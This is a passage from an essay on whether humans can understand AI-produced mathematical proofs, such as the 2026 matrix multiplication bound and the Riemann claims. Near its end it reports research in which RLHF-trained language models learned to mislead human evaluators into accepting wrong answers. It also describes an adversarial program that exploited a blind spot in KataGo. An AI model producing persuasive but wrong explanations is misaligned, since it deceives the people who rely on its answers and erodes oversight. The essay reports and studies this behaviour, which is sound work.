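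Professionals still need a head start of about two stones for an even game against the best Go programs. But in 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied its games until he understood the strategy well enough to explain it. He then used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

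### Four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues tried to teach a machine's ideas directly. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through examples.

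Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. Next they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played there and its predicted continuations. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is close to the third ability in the definition, applying an idea to a new case, but the evidence is weak. If each grandmaster had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved by luck one time in sixteen. There was no control group, so they may have improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle. The study counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the lessons showed moves without giving the reasons for them.

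### An obstacle from 1987

Mathematicians went further with a result on matrix multiplication that OpenAI published in October 2026. Matrices are tables of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$. The lowest exponent that methods can get arbitrarily close to is called $\omega$. It is at least 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries.

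Between 1990 and 2026, researchers lowered the upper limit on $\omega$ from 2.3755 to 2.371177. OpenAI's proof lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. When $n$ doubles, the work grows 8-fold with the school method, about 5.17-fold at the old limit and 4.76-fold at the new one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof is 13 pages long and doesn't construct a method for multiplying matrices.

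Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the main idea to an obstacle that Strassen met in 1987. Suppose we want to calculate $x_0y_i + x_iy_0$ for each $i$ from 1 to $q$. Done directly, this takes $2q$ multiplications. But for a very small number $\lambda$,

$$\frac{(x_0+\lambda x_i)(y_0+\lambda y_i) - x_0y_0}{\lambda} = x_0y_i + x_iy_0 + \lambda x_iy_i,$$

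and the last term is negligible. Each $i$ now needs one multiplication (dividing by a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't count), and all of them share the product $x_0y_0$, so $q+1$ are enough.

This looks like a very cheap way to multiply a $1 \times 2$ matrix by a $2 \times q$ matrix, which also involves $q$ sums of two products. If it were one, it would imply

$$\omega \le \frac{3\log(q+1)}{\log(2q)},$$

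which is about 2.321 for $q = 3$. It isn't one, because in a matrix product the second matrix supplies all the numbers that change with $i$. Here $y$ changes in one half of the sum and $x$ in the other. Strassen had to throw away part of the structure to get round this, and reached only 2.479.

OpenAI's proof shows how to keep nearly all of it. When many copies of the task are combined, the mismatched parts can be used to compute one large matrix product, and the extra computation per copy approaches zero. Li calls this the untwisting lemma. Applied to Strassen's example from 1987, it immediately gives about 2.321, which is better than anything people had achieved in the 39 years since.

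To reach 9/4, OpenAI's proof applies the idea to polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with $a$ coefficients each takes only $2a-1$ multiplications, because $2a-1$ values are enough to determine the product. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from this task. In their version, the measure is at least $a^{4/3}$ and at most $(2a-1)^{3/\omega}$, so

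$$a^{4/3} \le (2a-1)^{3/\omega}.$$

This has to hold however large $a$ is, so 4/3 can't exceed $3/\omega$, and $\omega$ is at most 9/4.

### What mathematicians did with it

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) provided an explanation by 22 October. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and the paper extends it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Following Uznański, another mathematician, it also applies the idea to rectangular matrices, showing for example that one can multiply an $n^2 \times n$ matrix by an $n \times n^2$ matrix in barely more than $n^4$ steps. No method can do much better, because the answer has $n^4$ entries.

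They also proved that the ingredients of the argument can't give a limit below 9/4 in any combination their proof covers, so a better limit requires a new idea. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives the explicit method that OpenAI's proof lacked. By 9 November, Doğan and colleagues could list seven other papers that simplified or extended the proof, and their own version replaces some of its more advanced theory.

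These mathematicians can explain why the proof works and where it stops working, and they have adapted it and applied it to new cases. Some of them may have used AI, and a paper doesn't show how much someone understands without help. But several groups explained the result with different tools, and Li connected it to a difficulty that specialists had known about for decades, which is strong evidence that people understood it. The argument was also easier to understand because it was short and used a theory that Strassen had developed in the 1980s.

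People have made other AI results understandable. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a solution to a problem of Paul Erdős that Liam Price obtained in April with GPT-5.4 Pro. Two people rewrote the solution so that others could read it. In May a group of eight used its main idea to give a cleaner proof of a related conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. In July Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medallist, rebuilt a counterexample to it from the multiplication of simple polynomials.

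*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a larger example. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's relevant zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent. Claude wrote around 31 million tokens (roughly 23 million words) of mathematics in the process. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and someone later found an independent proof by a different method.

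### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The proof about fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September has been much harder to follow. It runs to 166 pages, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, as far as anyone knew that month, nobody had read all of it. Even Tao has found it hard to understand, according to a New York Times article that the economist Filipe Campante cites.

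A mathematician could also spend a year on the written proof and come away with a false idea of why the theorem holds. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that when an AI translates between a written proof and Lean code, the two can differ, so the code may be correct while the written proof is wrong. The Indian Express reports criticism that OpenAI's code doesn't match the argument in its paper.

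So far this is evidence of a hard and perhaps badly written proof, not of one that people can't understand. *The Siren Call* says that people can presumably still read the 166 pages. It predicts that AI will soon produce proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime.

People may also understand a theorem without understanding its first proof. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims a stronger result. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the paper says that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. The proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. If it holds up, people may not need to master the longer first proof.

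The same could happen with the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of his own proof on the day of Alpöge's announcement. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without using AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the draft is 900 pages long. It is incomplete, but Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Its approach is completely different from Alpöge's, so it might explain why the hypothesis is true without making Claude's argument any clearer.

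Claude's argument may be hard to connect to what people know. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that this proof combines many things that people "had toyed with" but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. That first impression is weak evidence, and by early December specialists had worked on the proof for only a few weeks.

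### More proofs than readers

The quasi-Riemann and matrix results belong to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. The Indian Express reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of results, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error in one invalidated it and the two that relied on it. At least nine papers about the matrix bound appeared within weeks. If every family needed nine papers, mathematicians would have to write more than 3,000. The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức reports in *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* that Tao said about a dozen results in his own field had been solved and that he hadn't had time to read all the proofs.

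In his lecture *Math 2.0* at Caltech on 9 October, Tao argued that pursuing ever more solutions while ignoring mathematics' other goals has become "actively harmful" to the subject in the long run, according to The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but aren't the point of the journey. People often develop ideas worth more than the answer during fifty years of failing to solve a problem, and they may stop looking for such ideas if an AI solves it overnight.

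Tao (2026) had set out the reasons in August in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He describes five stages that a result should pass through. Somebody proves it, checks it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians digest it, and finally it enters the textbooks, often with a better proof than the first. AI has sped up the first two stages most, so he expects results to pile up before they reach the later ones.

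Unread proofs are a backlog that more time or more readers would clear, though the backlog can become permanent if nobody has a reason to read the proofs.

### Why anyone would bother

A single mathematician, William Thurston, once put understanding of his field at risk by proving theorems quickly and explaining them poorly. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he recalls proving a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He published proofs, but few people had the background they assumed. Other mathematicians began to leave the field because they heard he was leaving few problems to solve. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others how he thought.

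Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with Thurston's conclusion that the product of mathematics is understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, says that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. Those definitions ended up in a 700-page book by other people. But mathematicians give the best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems, so Bessis fears that AI could wreck the profession while barely touching its real purpose. Collas (2026) likewise calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

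*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a historical example. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then found a theory that shows which equations can be solved by taking roots. For example, $x^5 - 2 = 0$ can be, but $x^5 - x - 1 = 0$ can't. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory changed all of algebra.

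Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees no consensus among mathematicians on whether the goal of their subject is understanding or new truths. An engineer who only needs a fast way to multiply matrices may be content with a certificate that the method is correct. Premise 4 is about whether people can understand the solutions, so it doesn't depend on which view is right, but how many people try to understand them probably depends on it.

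Campante expects more demand for people who can explain what AI has done, because scarce things become valuable. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, which made them more worried about fakes. Afterwards they trusted all news less, including that newspaper's, but visited its site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

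The experiment is about trust, so the analogy is weaker where a machine can check the result. If a machine had confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people would need an expert only to explain why the hypothesis is true. Experts could charge for that explanation only as long as the AI didn't give a better one for free.

Ted Chiang's story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in *Nature* in June 2000, is set in a world where people with enhanced minds, called metahumans, make all the scientific discoveries. Nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. The metahumans share their findings in a form that other people can't understand, so ordinary scientists interpret metahuman writings or take metahuman devices apart. The narrator defends this work partly because the scientists may find uses that the metahumans overlooked.

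Chiang largely builds the claim that solutions would look like magic into his story by giving its metahumans little interest in explaining themselves. The people who interpreted the matrix proof in 2026 did better than Chiang's scientists, recovering what the AI had found and proving theorems that weren't in its paper.

### What programmers know about reading

Much of the difficulty may lie in how AI writes proofs. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Stan Letovsky suggests learning from software. For his doctorate in the 1980s, he recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained code. He also built a system that searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each one with its name, in the hope that the shorter version would be easier for people to understand.

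He proposes measuring a proof in a similar way, by its length when it can use concepts the reader already knows without explaining them. An AI can make a proof needlessly long by repeating an argument forty times instead of naming it. On this view, some proofs seem incomprehensible because nobody has yet looked for the right definitions.

Readers also have to learn the new definitions. Suppose an AI cuts a proof from 50,000 lines to 5,000 by introducing concepts that take 20,000 lines to define. A newcomer then has to read 25,000 lines instead of 50,000. If the next proof uses the same concepts, she has to read only the proof. Textbooks save readers a lot of work in this way, which is a good reason to expect that some proofs that look hopeless today will become understandable.

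But length isn't the only thing that makes code hard to understand. Within days of the Riemann announcement, people at Anthropic had cut the code to less than a two-hundredth of its original length, and no one claimed to understand it as a result. In a 1984 experiment, Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich gave programmers short programs with a line missing. Experts did much better than beginners when a program followed the usual conventions. They lost most of that advantage when it broke them, though the unconventional programs were no longer than the conventional ones.

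AI proofs may break conventions in a similar way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs refer to results further back than human proofs do, at a mean distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3. They also tend to rebuild an argument from foundations where a person would cite a known shortcut. The paper predicts that these habits make AI proofs harder to read, but it includes no tests with readers. If style is the problem, mathematicians can learn the new style or rewrite the proofs.

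### Explanations that AI writes

The AI could do the rewriting itself. Tao describes a test called First Proof, for which mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online. Experts judged four AI systems' answers for correctness and clarity. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave an answer that needed at most minor revisions.

A clear text can still teach badly. Tao finds that AI often explains trivial steps at length and rushes the new idea. He also thinks a proof can be too slick. A human author's struggle with a step usually shows in the text, perhaps as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers learn where to slow down.

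Worse, an explanation may satisfy its readers and be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models in a standard way, by rewarding answers that people were likely to approve. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Among people given a few minutes per answer, the share of wrong answers accepted rose after this training from 41 to 65 per cent on questions about long texts, and from 30 to 48 per cent on programming tasks.

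Developers can also train models for clarity. In another 2024 study, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a strong model for correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. People with limited time then judged its solutions more accurately, although it solved somewhat fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. *The Siren Call* says that nothing in an AI's training favours a readable proof over an unreadable one. This experiment suggests that developers could train AI to favour readable proofs, at least for easy problems.

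Readers can't tell whether an explanation is true or merely satisfying by how well they feel they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how these work. Afterwards most rated their understanding lower.

Testing readers on altered cases, as with the battery, could separate the two kinds of explanation if some readers got a fake. Suppose 30 mathematicians read an AI's explanation of a theorem, 30 others read an equally polished fake whose key steps sound right but are irrelevant, and another 30 read only the statement of the theorem. Everyone then judges, without an AI's help, whether each of 20 altered versions of the theorem is true. If the first group averages 16 right and the other two average 10, which is what guessing would give, the first group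 has learned something from the explanation. If all three groups average 10, but the readers of both texts rate their understanding at 8 out of 10, the explanation has only satisfied its readers.

The examiners should choose the altered versions after the AI has written its explanation, so that the AI can't coach readers for the test. They don't need to understand the theorem. An AI can prove or refute each altered version, and Lean can check the result, which gives the examiners a reliable answer key. They could also question readers in person. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and others want universities to strengthen oral defences, in which students answer questions about their work.

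It would be much harder to test whether people understand an AI's drug or tax reform. Lean can't be used to check whether an altered drug would be safe, so the examiners would need to run a trial for each altered version, and the answer key could take decades to complete.
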